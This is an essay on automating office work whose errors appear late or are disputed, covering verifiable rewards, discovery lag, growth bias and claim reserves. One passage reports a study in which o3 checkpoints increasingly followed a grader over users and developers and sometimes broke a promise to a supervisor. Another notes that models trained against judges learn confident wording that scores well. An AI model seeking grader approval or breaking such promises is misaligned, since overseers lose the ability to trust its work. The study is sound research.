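# Automating work whose mistakes appear late and are hard to judge

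## What makes a mistake at work quick or slow to discover

Companies and public bodies are giving AI agents a growing share of office work. An agent is an AI system that takes a series of actions with tools, such as email, a browser or a bank card, to reach a goal. Delegation means giving it authority to decide or act without approval of each step. Delegation is easiest to defend when someone would notice a mistake soon and could be certain it was one. Much programming comes close to this. In much of management and administration, a mistake takes months to surface, and people may still disagree about whether it was one. This difference predates computers, and some of the most useful accounts of it come from psychologists who studied human experts and economists who studied car repairs.

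Three ordinary tasks can serve as examples. A programmer writes a function that computes the sales tax on an invoice and runs it against a test suite, a set of small programs that check the function on inputs whose correct answers are already known. An accounts department closes the books for March, which the accounting firm GMA CPA describes as bringing the company's records into line with its bank statements, what customers owe it and what it owes suppliers. A department head picks one of five shortlisted candidates for a vacancy.

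| | Function with a test suite | Month-end closing | Choice of a new employee |
|---|---|---|---|
| Feedback delay | Seconds, for whatever the tests cover | Hours for a balance that fails to match; a year or more for a debt that the customer never pays | Months to years |
| Is the result visible? | Yes, as a pass or a fail | Partly: a mismatch shows, two errors that cancel out do not | Half of it: the new employee's work shows, the work the other four would have done never does |
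| Can people trace it to the decision? | Usually, often to one line of code | Often, through the ledger, with some labour | Seldom: training, colleagues and luck all play a part |
| Do people agree on what counts as right? | Yes, once they accept the tests | Mostly; estimates, such as how many debts will go bad, leave room for argument | Often not |
| Can someone undo it? | Yes, by editing the code and running the tests again | Usually, with a correcting entry; less easily once a lender has relied on the figures | At a price, and the other candidates may have taken other jobs |

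The middle column is the awkward one because closing a company's books is only partly arithmetic. The books can balance to the cent even when a repair bill is recorded under the wrong heading. *AuditBench*, a paper that tests language models on auditing, reports that auditors frequently miss errors even with extensive checks. The research team Penrose Labs used a human accountant's closing as the standard when measuring how well AI models close a real company's books, according to Public Accountant's *The experiment that suggests AI accountants won’t replace you (yet)*.

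Ground truth is the fact, if there is one, that settles whether a piece of work was right. Verification is finding out whether work is right, by test, by inspection or by waiting for the result. Feedback delay is the time between a decision and when anyone can first know its real result, and discovery lag is the time between a mistake and its discovery. The last two often differ. If a clerk pays a supplier twice in March, the bank statement shows it within days, but if nobody looks before the auditor comes in February, the discovery lag is eleven months. Inspection can make the discovery lag shorter than the feedback delay. A lawyer who rereads a draft contract may catch in an afternoon a bad clause that would otherwise have come to light in a dispute five years later. A company's undiscovered loss is the total cost of mistakes already made but not yet found, which includes the double payment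 until someone finds it.

### Late results and disputed results

When a bond analyst recommends a ten-year corporate bond, years may pass before anyone knows whether the company will pay, but if it misses a payment, nobody will dispute that it did. An employee may object to a performance review within hours of reading it, but no later event will settle whether the employee or the manager was right about "shows initiative", however long anyone waits.

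Past records also help more when mistakes appear late than when they are hard to judge. *Conditions for Intuitive Expertise* (Kahneman and Klein, 2009), a paper by two psychologists on when professional judgment deserves trust, gives personal loans as a case where algorithms have largely replaced human judges, making decisions fairer and faster at lower cost. Its conditions for building such an algorithm include a reliable, measurable criterion and a body of similar cases. A lender with twenty years of loan files has both, because the files already show which loans were repaid. Twenty years of performance reviews provide no comparable record, since they contain only managers' opinions.

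A proxy measure is a quantity available early that stands in for a result that comes late or that nobody can measure. A credit rating is a proxy for default, and over time people can compare old ratings with the defaults that followed to learn how far to trust them. Nobody can make that comparison for a score on "leadership potential" until people agree on what the score is supposed to predict.

Even a clear result can be a poor guide to whether a single decision was sound. A bond may default after a sensible purchase or pay in full after a reckless one. Kahneman and Klein point out that skill in poker is the ability to identify favourable bets, and that a player can improve at it without winning every bet. Judging an analyst therefore takes many bonds, especially since few default.

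*What Jobs Can AI Learn?* (2026) scored 17,951 pairings of an occupation with a task for how well AI systems could learn them through trial and reward. It used separate scales for how hard results are to judge and how dense the feedback is. The first scale runs from code that compiles to contested professional judgment, such as judging the outcomes of psychotherapy. The second treats sparse or delayed feedback as something that slows learning but doesn't rule it out.

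### When experience teaches and when it misleads

Kahneman and Klein expected to disagree about expert intuition but mostly agreed. Klein had studied commanders of firefighting companies, who had more than a decade of experience with real and imagined fires. They usually thought of one course of action and found that it was enough. Kahneman had assessed candidates for officer training in the Israeli army and felt sure of his verdicts. Figures from the training school then showed that the verdicts predicted almost nothing, but he still felt certain.

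Kahneman and Klein concluded that skilled intuition needs surroundings regular enough to contain valid cues, meaning signs that are related to what happens next, and long practice with feedback that is "both rapid and unequivocal". Work with a long feedback delay or no ground truth doesn't provide such feedback. Even rapid, clear feedback doesn't help when there is no pattern to learn. Stock prices, for example, arrive by the second and nobody disputes them, yet Kahneman and Klein see little reason to trust a trader's hunch about a particular share, because the price would already reflect any public information that predicted it.

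The conclusion has held up. In a later handbook chapter, *Expertise in Decision Making*, Larrick and Feiler describe a consensus that people develop expertise in decisions only under conditions that researchers can specify. An earlier review by the psychologist James Shanteau, which Kahneman and Klein draw on, sorted professions by whether experience made people good at them. Those who did well included accountants, livestock judges and test pilots, and those who did badly included personnel selectors, stockbrokers and court judges.

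The psychologist Robin Hogarth named these two settings "kind" and "wicked" learning environments. In a kind environment, people receive accurate and timely feedback (Hogarth, 2002, *Deciding analytically or trusting your intuition?*). In a wicked one, feedback is missing or misleading, and people can grow confident in answers that are quite wrong. Didau (2015), in *Is teaching a 'wicked' game?*, quotes Hogarth's example of each: the meteorologist, who soon learns whether it rained, works in a kind environment, and the physician in an emergency room works in a wicked one.

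Misleading feedback can do harm even when it is fast and clear. Hogarth, Lejarraga and Soyer (2015), in *The two settings of kind and wicked learning environments*, retell the story of a New York physician in the early twentieth century who was famous for spotting typhoid before its symptoms showed. The physician felt patients' tongues to make each prediction, and the predictions always came true because the physician's hands carried the disease from one mouth to the next. Each new case then seemed to confirm the physician's skill.

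Their general explanation is that people learn in one setting, apply what they learned in another, and make mistakes where the two don't match. Their example is an employer who selects staff with a test. If past and present applicants are alike and the test is merely imprecise, the environment is still kind, because the employer's errors will be random. The environment is wicked if the employer sees job performance only for people who scored above the cut-off, and so never learns how the others would have done. It is also wicked if the local university has lowered its admission standards and the employer hasn't noticed that the applicants are different, or if the employer gives its recruits excellent mentors and then credits the test for their success. These errors are systematic, so a larger sample may not help. This qualifies the example of the lender above, which has no repayment records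 for the people it turned away.

Ordinary supervision has similar blind spots. Hogarth and colleagues note that a manager sees when an employee falls short of a task, but is unlikely to see how much more the employee could have done on days when everything got finished. A manager who drops a new procedure after a bad first week has had prompt feedback, but will never find out whether the second month would have been better.

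### Work that the buyer cannot judge

Psychologists asked what people can learn from doing a piece of work, while economists studied the position of the person paying for it, which a firm that delegates work shares. Economists already distinguished goods a buyer can judge before purchase, such as a coat chosen for its colour, from goods a buyer can judge only by using them, such as a restaurant meal. In *Free Competition and the Optimal Amount of Fraud*, Darby and Karni (1973) added credence goods, whose quality the buyer cannot judge even after use without paying for more information. Their example, reproduced in *Contesting Fake News* by Rehsmann, Roussillon and Schweinzer (2023), is the removal of an appendix. The operation was right if the organ was diseased, but a patient who feels fine afterwards cannot tell whether it was.

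*On Doctors, Mechanics, and Computer Specialists* (Dulleck and Kerschbamer, 2006), a survey and model of such markets, uses car repair as its standard example. A car breaks down and needs a small adjustment, but the mechanic replaces the engine. The car runs, so the owner doesn't notice that the repair on the bill was more than the car needed. The mechanic can also do too little work, or make the small adjustment and charge for a new engine.

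Which of these happens depends on what the owner can check. Suppose the owner pays only if the car runs. Doing too little then earns nothing, so a dishonest mechanic does the cheap repair and bills for the expensive one. If the owner also asks for the old parts, the mechanic can no longer bill for work not done. The remaining option is to replace sound parts, which an owner who knows little about engines will not recognise as sound. Checking one aspect of the work moves the cheating to an aspect that nobody checks. Dulleck and Kerschbamer cite a US government survey that classed more than half of car repairs as unnecessary, and a Swiss study in which the average person was a third more likely to undergo one of seven major operations than physicians and their families were. Both figures are old and second-hand, but the Swiss comparison is useful because physicians are the patients best able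 to judge the advice.

With a credence good, unlike a performance review, there is a correct answer about what the buyer needs, which the buyer does not know but the seller or a second expert can provide. Dulleck and Kerschbamer assume in their model that the seller knows this answer. A firm that delegates to an AI agent cannot always assume the same of the agent, because the agent may be wrong without any sign of it in its own records.

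### Quick and slow tasks within one job

Programming can seem kind and management wicked. *Kind and Wicked* (2024), a software blog post, calls computer science a kind environment because the rules of a programming language are well defined and compilers, the programs that translate code for the machine, flag errors at once. This is true of the sales-tax function, and it is also why a passed test can serve as a training signal for AI.

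Some software faults also take a long time to discover. A login page with no limit on password attempts will pass any test suite that doesn't check for one, and the hole may stay open for years until an intruder finds it. Once that happens, nobody disputes that it was a fault. Code that is hard to maintain is more difficult to judge. It works on the day of delivery, but two years later changes take a week instead of an afternoon, and the engineers may disagree about whether the original design was bad or the business changed. For the customer, software is a credence good. Dulleck, Kerschbamer and Sutter, in *The Economics of Credence Goods*, name the provision of software programs as a prime example, along with medical treatment and taxi rides in an unknown city. In *Kindness, Wickedness and Safety*, Brooker (2019), an engineer at Amazon Web Services, urges engineers to build kind systems,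 which suggests that software is not kind by nature.

Managers make plenty of mistakes that come out the same day. A rota leaves the Saturday shift empty, two clients arrive for the same meeting room, or the salary list goes to the whole company instead of the payroll office. These mistakes are easy to spot, and nobody defends them as a matter of opinion.

The five properties in the table belong to tasks, and a job is made up of many tasks. *Are We Automating the Joy Out of Work?* (2026) reports that O*NET, the database researchers commonly use to describe American occupations, divides 923 occupations into 18,796 tasks, or about twenty each. O*NET also records how often people perform each task, from hourly to yearly or less. Frequency matters too, because someone who does a task once a year gets little practice at it, even if the feedback is prompt.

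Sorting tasks by how easy they are to check is a matter of judgment. Gan (2026), in *Execution and Evaluation*, scored 19,265 O*NET task statements to separate producing a first version of something from judging whether it is correct. On a sample of 200 tasks, the scores correlated at 0.81 with the average of four human coders, but the coders disagreed substantially with one another. Any estimate of how much office work is easy to check should therefore have a wide margin of error.

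Kahneman and Klein call the human side of this "fractionated expertise" and think it is the norm. Auditors who are expert with hard data such as unpaid customer bills may be much worse at spotting signs of fraud, and weather forecasters predict temperature better than hail. Kahneman thought this unevenness was dangerous because confidence carries over from one task to another. Finance professionals and intelligence analysts earn their confidence on short-term work, where they get ample feedback, but they are also confident in their long-term judgments, where feedback is late, sparse and ambiguous.

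## Why automation advances fastest where results can be checked at once

A programmer runs a test suite to check whether a sales-tax function works. An AI company can use the same suite to train a model that writes such functions, and the finished agent can run it to check its own work. Work whose results take a long time to appear offers neither advantage directly. This partly explains why agents became good at programming before they became good at management.

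### How a check trains a model

A language model first learns from text by predicting what comes next. It then goes through reinforcement learning, in which it tries something, receives a score, and becomes more likely to repeat what scored well. If an automatic check, such as a test, computes the score, the score is called a verifiable reward and the method is called reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards.

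Suppose the task is the sales-tax function. The model makes eight attempts, which differ because its output is partly random. A program tests each attempt and scores it 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. If two pass, the average score is 0.25. In a simple version of the method, each passing attempt then counts as 0.75 above average and each failing one as 0.25 below. Training adjusts the model's weights, the numbers that determine its output, to make the steps in the passing attempts more likely and the steps in the failing ones less likely. This repeats with other tasks, many thousands of times. If all eight attempts pass or all eight fail, every score equals the average and the model learns nothing, so developers look for tasks that the model solves some of the time.

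Once someone has written the tests, scoring each attempt takes only computing time. Nobody has to show the model a good solution or explain what was wrong with a bad one.

Reinforcement learning can still improve a model that has already had a lot of it. *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) describes a coding model that Cognition built from Kimi K3, which had already undergone extensive reinforcement learning for coding. Further reinforcement learning added five to six points on many benchmarks. Epoch AI's *Have AI capabilities accelerated* finds that several measures of AI ability began rising faster at about the time the first reasoning models appeared in 2024, but adds that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose correctness is harder to verify.

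### How the same check helps on the job

An agent writing the sales-tax function can run the tests, see that the function returned 8.20 instead of the expected 8.25, correct the rounding and try again. If each attempt independently has a 30% chance of being right, the chance that at least one of five is right is 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%. The agent benefits from the extra attempts only if it can tell which one succeeded. If it writes five hiring recommendations and has no test for them, it has to pick one using its own judgment, and its odds may be little better than 30%.

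Some checks exist only during training. The blog post *Rethinking verifiability* distinguishes a coding task that comes with its own tests from a competition mathematics problem whose answer only the trainer holds. The answer key can train a model, but it doesn't help a user who brings a new problem. An agent that closes a company's books each month can still check its work after training by comparing the books with the bank statement, but this won't reveal a repair bill recorded under the wrong heading.

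### Verifier's law

The AI researcher Jason Wei turned the general pattern into a rule. Wei (2025), in *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, proposes that the ease of training AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is, and that AI will solve every task that is both solvable and easy to verify. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable:

- Everyone agrees on what a good solution is.
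- Checking a solution takes a few seconds.
- Many solutions can go through the check at the same time.
- The result of the check follows the real quality of the solution closely.
- It is easy to rank many solutions to the same problem from better to worse.

A pass-or-fail test doesn't meet the last condition, but an average over many examples can provide a graded score.

Some problems meet all five conditions, such as finding the smallest hexagon that can hold eleven hexagons of a given size. Google's AlphaEvolve works on such problems by what Wei calls a clever form of guess-and-check. A new diet is at the other extreme, because it takes a moment to propose and years to verify. Much of management is similar. A director may need only an afternoon to propose merging two departments, but three years later the staff may still disagree about whether the merger helped.

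"Law" is a strong word for this relationship, since nobody has a unit for verifiability and "proportional" can only be meant loosely. The main evidence is that AI has solved most proposed benchmarks, nearly all of which are easy to verify. But Wei also notes that a benchmark without the first four properties would struggle to become popular. The record therefore contains few hard-to-check tasks on which AI could have succeeded or failed. It is much stronger evidence for the claim that AI will solve easily checked tasks than for any claim about what AI won't solve.

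A task can also be made easier to check. Wei points out that preparing an answer key or thorough tests beforehand makes every later check quick. For an office, that might mean writing down what a correct expense claim contains before an agent processes any.

### What a year's delay does to training

If a coding attempt takes ten minutes, including the tests, a thousand copies of a model working in parallel produce 144,000 graded attempts a day. A company that hires 100 people a year and judges each choice after twelve months gets no graded decisions in the first year and about two a week after that. At that rate, it would need 1,440 years to collect as many graded results as the coding agents produce in one day.

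The delay also makes each step harder. The company can't let the model fill the same vacancy eight times and compare the results, since it hires only one candidate. The eventual score depends partly on the new employee's manager, the pay and the state of the business. By the time it arrives, the company may have replaced the model that made the choice. The hiring agent gets no error message, and once a poor choice becomes clear, trying again means dismissing someone.

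Another difficulty is credit assignment, the problem of telling which of many earlier actions caused a result. An agent might take 200 actions to fill a vacancy, from wording the advertisement to setting the salary. If the new employee leaves after eleven months, any of those actions may be to blame, or none. A single score at the end counts for or against all 200 equally. The same crude scoring works tolerably well in programming because there are thousands of attempts to compare. Useful actions appear more often in successful attempts, while irrelevant actions appear equally often in successful attempts and failed ones, so their effects cancel out.

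Suppose a new style of interview raises the share of hires who work out from 50% to 55%, a valuable improvement. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of a false alarm (the usual statistical standard), an employer would have to compare about 1,560 people hired the new way with 1,560 hired the old way. At 100 hires a year, that would take about 31 years. The thousand coding agents produce the same number of graded attempts in about half an hour.

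### Substitutes for the real result

When results come late but are not disputed, developers can train a model on old cases, such as a lender's past loans, instead of waiting for new results. They can do this even though the records have gaps.

Another way around the delay is to write a rubric, a list of criteria for good work. A rubric for a hiring recommendation might require the agent to address every requirement of the job and to support each statement about a candidate with something from the application. A simple program can't check these criteria, so developers often use a judge model, an AI model that grades another model's work. It can score a recommendation within seconds, which is fast enough for training. Developers can also build a simulated environment, such as a software model of a shop, in which a year of trading takes an hour and the final bank balance is the score.

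Each of these provides a proxy measure. A recommendation can satisfy every line of the rubric and still favour the wrong person. A judge model may give higher marks to long, confident answers, and skills that earn money in a simulated shop may work only if customers behave as the programmers imagined. Such small errors matter more in training than in an ordinary assessment because training searches thousands of attempts for whatever scores well, so the model will learn to use confident wording if it earns an extra point.

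Good rubrics also take a lot of work. *Introducing FrontierCode* (Lu, Pan and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark, or standard test for models, that covers code quality as well as correctness. More than twenty experienced maintainers of open-source projects, the people who decide which changes go into a program, wrote the tasks and spent over 40 hours on each. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that grading by rubric is subjective. To limit the problem, they tried to trick their graders, calibrated them, and had a researcher review every task by hand. A project's maintainer has the authority to settle what counts as acceptable code, but few offices have anyone with that authority over what counts as a good performance review.

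Training with a grader can also teach a model to look for what the grader rewards. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, studied versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in one reinforcement learning run that included no safety training. They further trained two copies of each version on invented documents. One copy's documents described graders that reward one style of Python code, while users or OpenAI's leadership prefer another, and the other copy's documents reversed these preferences. The difference in how often the two copies used a given style showed how far the model followed the grader.

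That difference tended to grow from the early versions to the late ones. It stayed small when the documents set two authorities other than the grader against each other. Højmark and colleagues found something similar in a test of honesty, in which the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a tool that it needed to finish the task. What the model had learned about the grader affected whether it kept its promise far more in the late version than in the early one.

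The experiment used one training run and beliefs that the researchers planted, so it doesn't show how common the tendency is in commercial models. But it does show a particular problem for slow work. A model that follows the grader behaves the same as one that follows its developers' intentions, as long as the grader rewards the right thing. The two behave differently when the grader is wrong or absent, and in a task like hiring it could take a year for anyone to notice.

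### Does skill carry over to work without checks?

People draw two opposite conclusions from this, and the evidence from the past sixteen months fits neither in its simple form. Some conclude that AI will master programming and mathematics but remain poor at everything else, because progress stops where results cannot be checked. Others conclude that models learn general skills from checkable tasks and then apply them to other work.

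In August 2025, METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, published a result that supported the first conclusion. It gave an agent based on Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early that year, 18 tasks from two large open-source projects. The tasks had taken human maintainers 1.3 hours on average. The agent's code passed the maintainers' tests 38% of the time (±19 percentage points). METR staff read 15 of the submissions and judged that none was ready to add to the project as it stood. Four of the 15 had passed every test but still needed an estimated 26 minutes of repair each, for faults such as thin test coverage and poor documentation.

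The sample was small, and both projects had unusually high standards. METR also noticed that the agent had made some progress on the qualities the tests didn't cover, and suggested that these might be improving just as fast from a lower starting point.

Later results at least partly support that suggestion. Cognition's *FrontierCode 2.0* (2026), the successor to the benchmark that Lu and colleagues described, gives agents loosely worded requests and grades the code on whether the project's maintainers would accept it. One criterion is thoroughness. If the request mentions a bug in one place and the same bug exists in another, the agent should fix both. Claude Opus 5.5 scored 45.5% and GPT-6 Astra 42.8%, and in November 2026 Anthropic reported 49.1% for Claude Fable 5.2. Each score is an average of marks for quality, with zero for any solution that has a disqualifying fault, so it isn't the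 share of changes that maintainers would accept. The scores also can't be compared directly with METR's zero out of 15, because the tasks and grading differ. But they show that models now meet many standards that ordinary tests leave out.

The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, extends the comparison beyond code. They gave agents freelance projects that clients had paid for and counted how often the result was at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent met that standard on 2.5% of projects. In November 2026 Anthropic reported 41.3% for Claude Fable 5.2. No automatic test decides whether a freelancer's work is good enough, so a rise of that size in thirteen months is difficult to reconcile with the idea that progress stops on work that can't be checked automatically.

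The gap between checkable and uncheckable work hasn't closed, however. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) updated METR's measurements in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*. METR's main measure is the time horizon, which is how long a skilled person takes to do tasks that a model completes half the time. It was about an hour in March 2025. Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*, reports that on tasks with checkable answers, the newest models now manage work that takes a person several days, and that this length doubles about every 3.6 months.

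METR also included a few tasks that call for judgment. In one, models designed tests of AI ability for METR's researchers. METR staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Yet METR rated newer models such as Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar" on this task, whereas models a year earlier were "clearly below the bar". The two verdicts are hard to reconcile, but both place the models near the bar. In another task, models were worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Faisal notes that the judgment tasks are too few to support a forecast and that most of the human completion times in the new suite are estimates.

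OpenAI's internal figures fit this pattern. Its *Research acceleration* (2026) covers the tasks that the company's researchers hand to agents. According to The Rundown AI's *OpenAI says agents finish nearly half of tasks* (2026), agents working without help completed 46% of tasks worth two to four hours of human work in October, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13% to 35%. The mix of tasks changed over the period, so some of the rise may come from researchers learning what to delegate. The researchers OpenAI interviewed still complained about the agents' judgment, but they also credited its coding agent, Codex, with helping to produce key ideas for training GPT-6.2 Astra.

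These success rates are well below what METR's time horizons would suggest. Faisal reports a calculation of the difference by the investor Ramez Naam, based on internal data that OpenAI and Google DeepMind had published. Naam estimated that the 80% time horizon, the length of task that agents complete 80% of the time, was about 16 minutes for real tasks at OpenAI and nine minutes at Google. Estimates extrapolated from METR's chart were 41 and 33 times as long, respectively. A missing check is only one possible reason for the difference, because real assignments are also often vague and depend on colleagues' unwritten knowledge. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan, in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI* (2026), also see a widening gap between verifiable and open-ended tasks.

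So ability on work without automatic checks is rising quickly, from a lower level. The reason is less clear. Skill may carry over from checkable tasks. Cognition's two benchmarks slightly support this, since its further training of Kimi K3 raised the score by 5.8 points on the older FrontierCode 1.1 and by a similar 6.2 points on the stricter 2.0. But AI companies may also have extended the checks, by training models with rubrics and judge models on work that no test covers. Code quality, for example, becomes partly checkable once maintainers write down what they would accept. Outsiders can't separate the two explanations without knowing what each company trained on.

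If skill carries over by itself, agents should improve at management tasks such as hiring or planning a reorganisation, even though nobody can score that work quickly. If the improvement depends on rubrics, it will go furthest where experts can recognise good work on sight, and agents may learn to write recommendations that look excellent but turn out badly. None of these benchmarks can show which is true, because they all grade work on delivery. If a benchmark waited a year for the real results, they would apply to a model that most firms had stopped using, because the time horizon grows about tenfold in twelve months at METR's rate of doubling.

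## How undiscovered mistakes build up over time

While a firm waits to learn how its delegated work turned out, the agent keeps working and making mistakes. The number of undiscovered mistakes depends on how often they occur and how long each takes to find.

### Why a longer discovery lag means a larger loss

Little's law, a result from the mathematics of queues, connects the two. If 20 customers an hour enter a shop and stay for half an hour on average, the shop will contain ten customers on average. Mistakes enter a firm's records when someone makes them and leave when someone finds them, so the same rule applies:

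undiscovered mistakes = mistakes per month × average discovery lag in months

The undiscovered loss is the number of undiscovered mistakes multiplied by their average cost. Suppose an agent pays 5,000 invoices a month and gets 1% of them wrong, at a cost of $200 each. That makes 50 mistakes a month, costing $10,000. If people find each mistake after a day, the undiscovered loss is about $333 at any time. If they take nine months, it is $90,000 across 450 invoices, even though the agent is just as accurate. Shortening the lag from nine months to one would reduce the undiscovered loss as much as cutting the error rate from 1% to about 0.11%.

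A firm that finds a double payment still has to get the money back, and a supplier is more likely to refund one from last week than one from last year. Finding a mistake early also lets the firm correct the cause before it produces more mistakes.

Some mistakes, such as a wrong rent in a lease record, keep costing money until someone finds them. Suppose an agent makes one such error a month, each costs $200 a month, and each takes exactly nine months to find. The firm then has nine undiscovered errors, on average four and a half months old, that have cost it $8,100. If each error takes eighteen months to find, the firm has eighteen, averaging nine months old, and the loss is $32,400. Doubling the time it takes to find an error quadruples the loss, because there are twice as many undiscovered errors and they have lasted twice as long on average.

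Mistakes can also be harder to price than in the invoice example. A double payment loses a firm money if it goes unnoticed, but an underpaid tax bill does so only if someone finds it. In *Priced, not passed*, Theodoro and Theodoro (2026) test AI agents that audit the accounts of invented Brazilian companies. To calculate the expected cost of missing one class of mistake, they add a 75% fine to the amount involved and multiply the total by the chance that the tax authority inspects the accounts. Missing a mistake of R$40,000 (Brazilian reais) has an expected cost of R$3,500 if that chance is 5% and R$28,000 if it is 40%. Theodoro and Theodoro assume this chance because they have no measurement of it. A firm that expects few inspections therefore has little financial reason to look for this kind of mistake.

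### How long people take to find fraud

The nine-month lag in the invoice example is not extreme. The Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE) regularly collects cases of people defrauding their employers. *Occupational Fraud 2026*, the latest edition of its Report to the Nations, covers 2,402 cases that its members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025. The median fraud ran for 12 months before anyone detected it and cost $104,000. The median duration was 18 months in the 2016 edition, but it has stayed at 12 since 2022.

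The lag varied with the type of fraud and how it was discovered. Thefts of cash on hand lasted a median of nine months, false expense claims 18 months and falsified financial statements 24 months. Frauds found through surveillance or monitoring had lasted a median of six months, those found by reconciling accounts eight months, and those the firm learned of from the police 24 months.

Tips exposed 43% of the frauds, compared with 15% for internal audit and 13% for management review. More than half of the tips came from employees, so nearly a quarter of all the frauds were exposed by employees who noticed something and reported it. A firm that replaces a team of clerks with an agent loses some of the people who might have noticed a fraud.

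These figures are an imperfect baseline for honest mistakes. Fraudsters hid what they did in all but 11% of the cases, so honest mistakes may be quicker to find. On the other hand, the survey can't include undiscovered frauds. Little's law also uses the mean lag, which must be longer than the median here because 5% of the frauds ran for more than five years.

Those longest frauds had a median loss of $1,115,000, compared with $40,000 for frauds caught within six months. Time explains only part of the difference, because owners and executives stole faster than other staff and also went undetected for longer, at a median of 23 months compared with eight for ordinary employees.

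### Why a growing system looks safer than it is

Firms often judge a new system by dividing the mistakes found this month by the decisions made this month. If the system is making more decisions each month, this understates its error rate, because the mistakes come from earlier months, when it made fewer decisions.

The size of the error follows from a short calculation. Suppose an agent makes N decisions a month, N grows at a continuous rate g, and a fraction e of the decisions are wrong. People find undiscovered mistakes at a rate m, which makes the average lag 1/m. Once growth has been steady for some time, the number of undiscovered mistakes, U, also grows at rate g. Its growth equals new mistakes minus discoveries:

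gU = eN − mU, so U = eN/(m + g)

Discoveries are mU a month. Dividing by N gives the error rate that the firm sees:

apparent error rate = e × m/(m + g)

If volume doubles every three months, g is about 0.23 a month. If the average lag is nine months, m is about 0.11. The fraction m/(m + g) is therefore about 0.32, so a true error rate of 1% appears as about 0.32%. At 80,000 invoices a month, the agent would make 800 mistakes and people would find about 260. The other 540 would join a backlog of about 2,300 mistakes. At $200 each, the backlog would total nearly $470,000.

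The formula assumes that some mistakes appear early and others late. If every mistake took exactly nine months to appear, the apparent rate would be even more misleading, at 0.125%, because this month's discoveries would all come from work done when volume was an eighth of what it is now.

When growth stops, the apparent rate starts to climb towards 1%, reaching about 0.75% after nine months, although the agent is no worse than before. A manager who sees the rise may blame whatever the firm changed that month. A pilot project that expands quickly because its early figures look good is especially prone to this, since the expansion itself keeps the apparent rate low.

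### How insurers count claims that nobody has reported

Insurers have long had the same problem. A driver who has an accident in December may not claim until March, and a worker may take years to connect an illness with a former workplace. An insurer that counted only the claims it had received would underestimate what it owed. Insurers therefore set money aside for claims that are "incurred but not reported", meaning that the loss has happened but the insurer hasn't heard about it.

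To estimate how many there are, the insurer groups claims by the year of the accident and records how each group grows. In this invented example, nobody reports a claim more than two years after the year of the accident.

| Year of accident | Reported by the end of that year | One year later | Two years later |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 600 | 900 | 1,000 |
| 2024 | 630 | 945 | not yet known |
| 2025 | 660 | not yet known | not yet known |

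In both years with enough data, claims grew by half in the year after the accidents. Claims for 2023 accidents then grew by another ninth the following year. If later years follow the same pattern, accidents in 2024 will lead to 1,050 claims in total, and those in 2025 to 1,100. The insurer has received 945 claims for 2024 and 660 for 2025, so it should expect another 545. At $4,000 each, it needs a reserve of $2.18 million.

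A firm can make the same table for an agent, with a row for each month of decisions and a column for each month that has passed since. This removes the growth bias, because the firm compares each month's mistakes with that month's volume. The firm can use the estimate to help decide how much money to hold back, or how many decisions to let the agent make before results arrive.

The method works only if new decisions go wrong in the same pattern as old ones. An insurer's customers change slowly, but a firm may switch to a new AI model several times a year. If mistakes take up to two years to surface, the firm may never have a complete row for the model it is using. Insurers face a similar gap when they introduce a new type of policy, and they begin with a loss rate assumed from comparable business. A firm can instead inspect a random sample of the agent's work, but it must decide how large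 the sample needs to be.

### What a clean record proves

An inspector who checks 300 randomly chosen files and finds nothing wrong can be 95% confident that the error rate is no more than about 1%, but can't conclude that it is zero. If 1% of all files were wrong, the chance of drawing 300 good ones would be 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 5%, and it would be smaller at any higher error rate.

By a general shortcut called the rule of three, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3/n after n cases with no failures. The rule comes from solving (1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05 for the failure rate p, and the 3 is −ln 0.05, rounded.

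For the agent that pays 5,000 invoices a month, the error rate could thus still be as high as about 1% after an inspector finds 300 clean files. At a nine-month lag, that rate led to an undiscovered loss of $90,000. The inspector would need 3,000 clean files to lower the limit to 0.1%. If thirty new employees all turn out well, the failure rate for hires could still be as high as about 10%. A company that hires 100 people a year and judges each after twelve months would need almost sixteen months to collect even that much evidence.

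Someone also has to know that each case went well. The firm learns almost nothing from 30 people who started last month and haven't yet failed, or from 300 files that nobody has complained about. If an inspector notices only half of the mistakes in the files, the limit doubles, to 2% for 300 files.

The rule also assumes that the cases are independent, which is doubtful when one agent does all the work. An agent that misreads one of a supplier's invoices may misread all of them. If the 300 files come from ten suppliers and the agent gets each supplier's files all right or all wrong, the inspector has in effect checked only ten cases, and the limit is closer to 30%.

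### Mistakes that later decisions build on

The mistakes discussed so far don't affect later work. A double payment in March doesn't make the April payments less accurate. But if an agent records a one-off sale as a monthly subscription, the sales forecast will be too high, and the firm may hire staff and order stock to match. Each of those decisions may be sensible given the forecast, which makes the original mistake harder to recognise.

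Suppose the agent in the earlier model makes 50 original mistakes a month with an average lag of nine months, but each undiscovered mistake also causes a new one every eighteen months on average. Someone has to find each new mistake separately. The backlog then settles at 900 mistakes instead of 450. If each undiscovered mistake causes another every nine months, the backlog keeps growing, because undiscovered mistakes cause new ones as fast as people find them and the agent still makes 50 original mistakes a month.

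The model is simpler than real firms, where finding an original mistake often exposes the ones that followed from it. It still shows that when mistakes cause more mistakes, lengthening the discovery lag past a certain point can turn a large but stable loss into one that grows without limit.

### A year of closing the books

Bookkeeping offers a direct test of how mistakes build up, because each month's closing balances are the next month's opening balances. For AccountingBench, published in 2025 under the title *Can LLMs Do Accounting?*, Penrose Labs gave AI models available by that summer a year of financial records from a real software company with millions of dollars in revenue and had them close the books month by month.

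In Penrose's results, as quoted by Public Accountant, the strongest models' balances were typically within 1% of a human accountant's after the first month. Later in the year they were off by more than 15%, or about half a million dollars. The models put some transactions in the wrong category and recorded others before establishing what the source data meant. They then had difficulty correcting the entries and eventually stopped attempting to.

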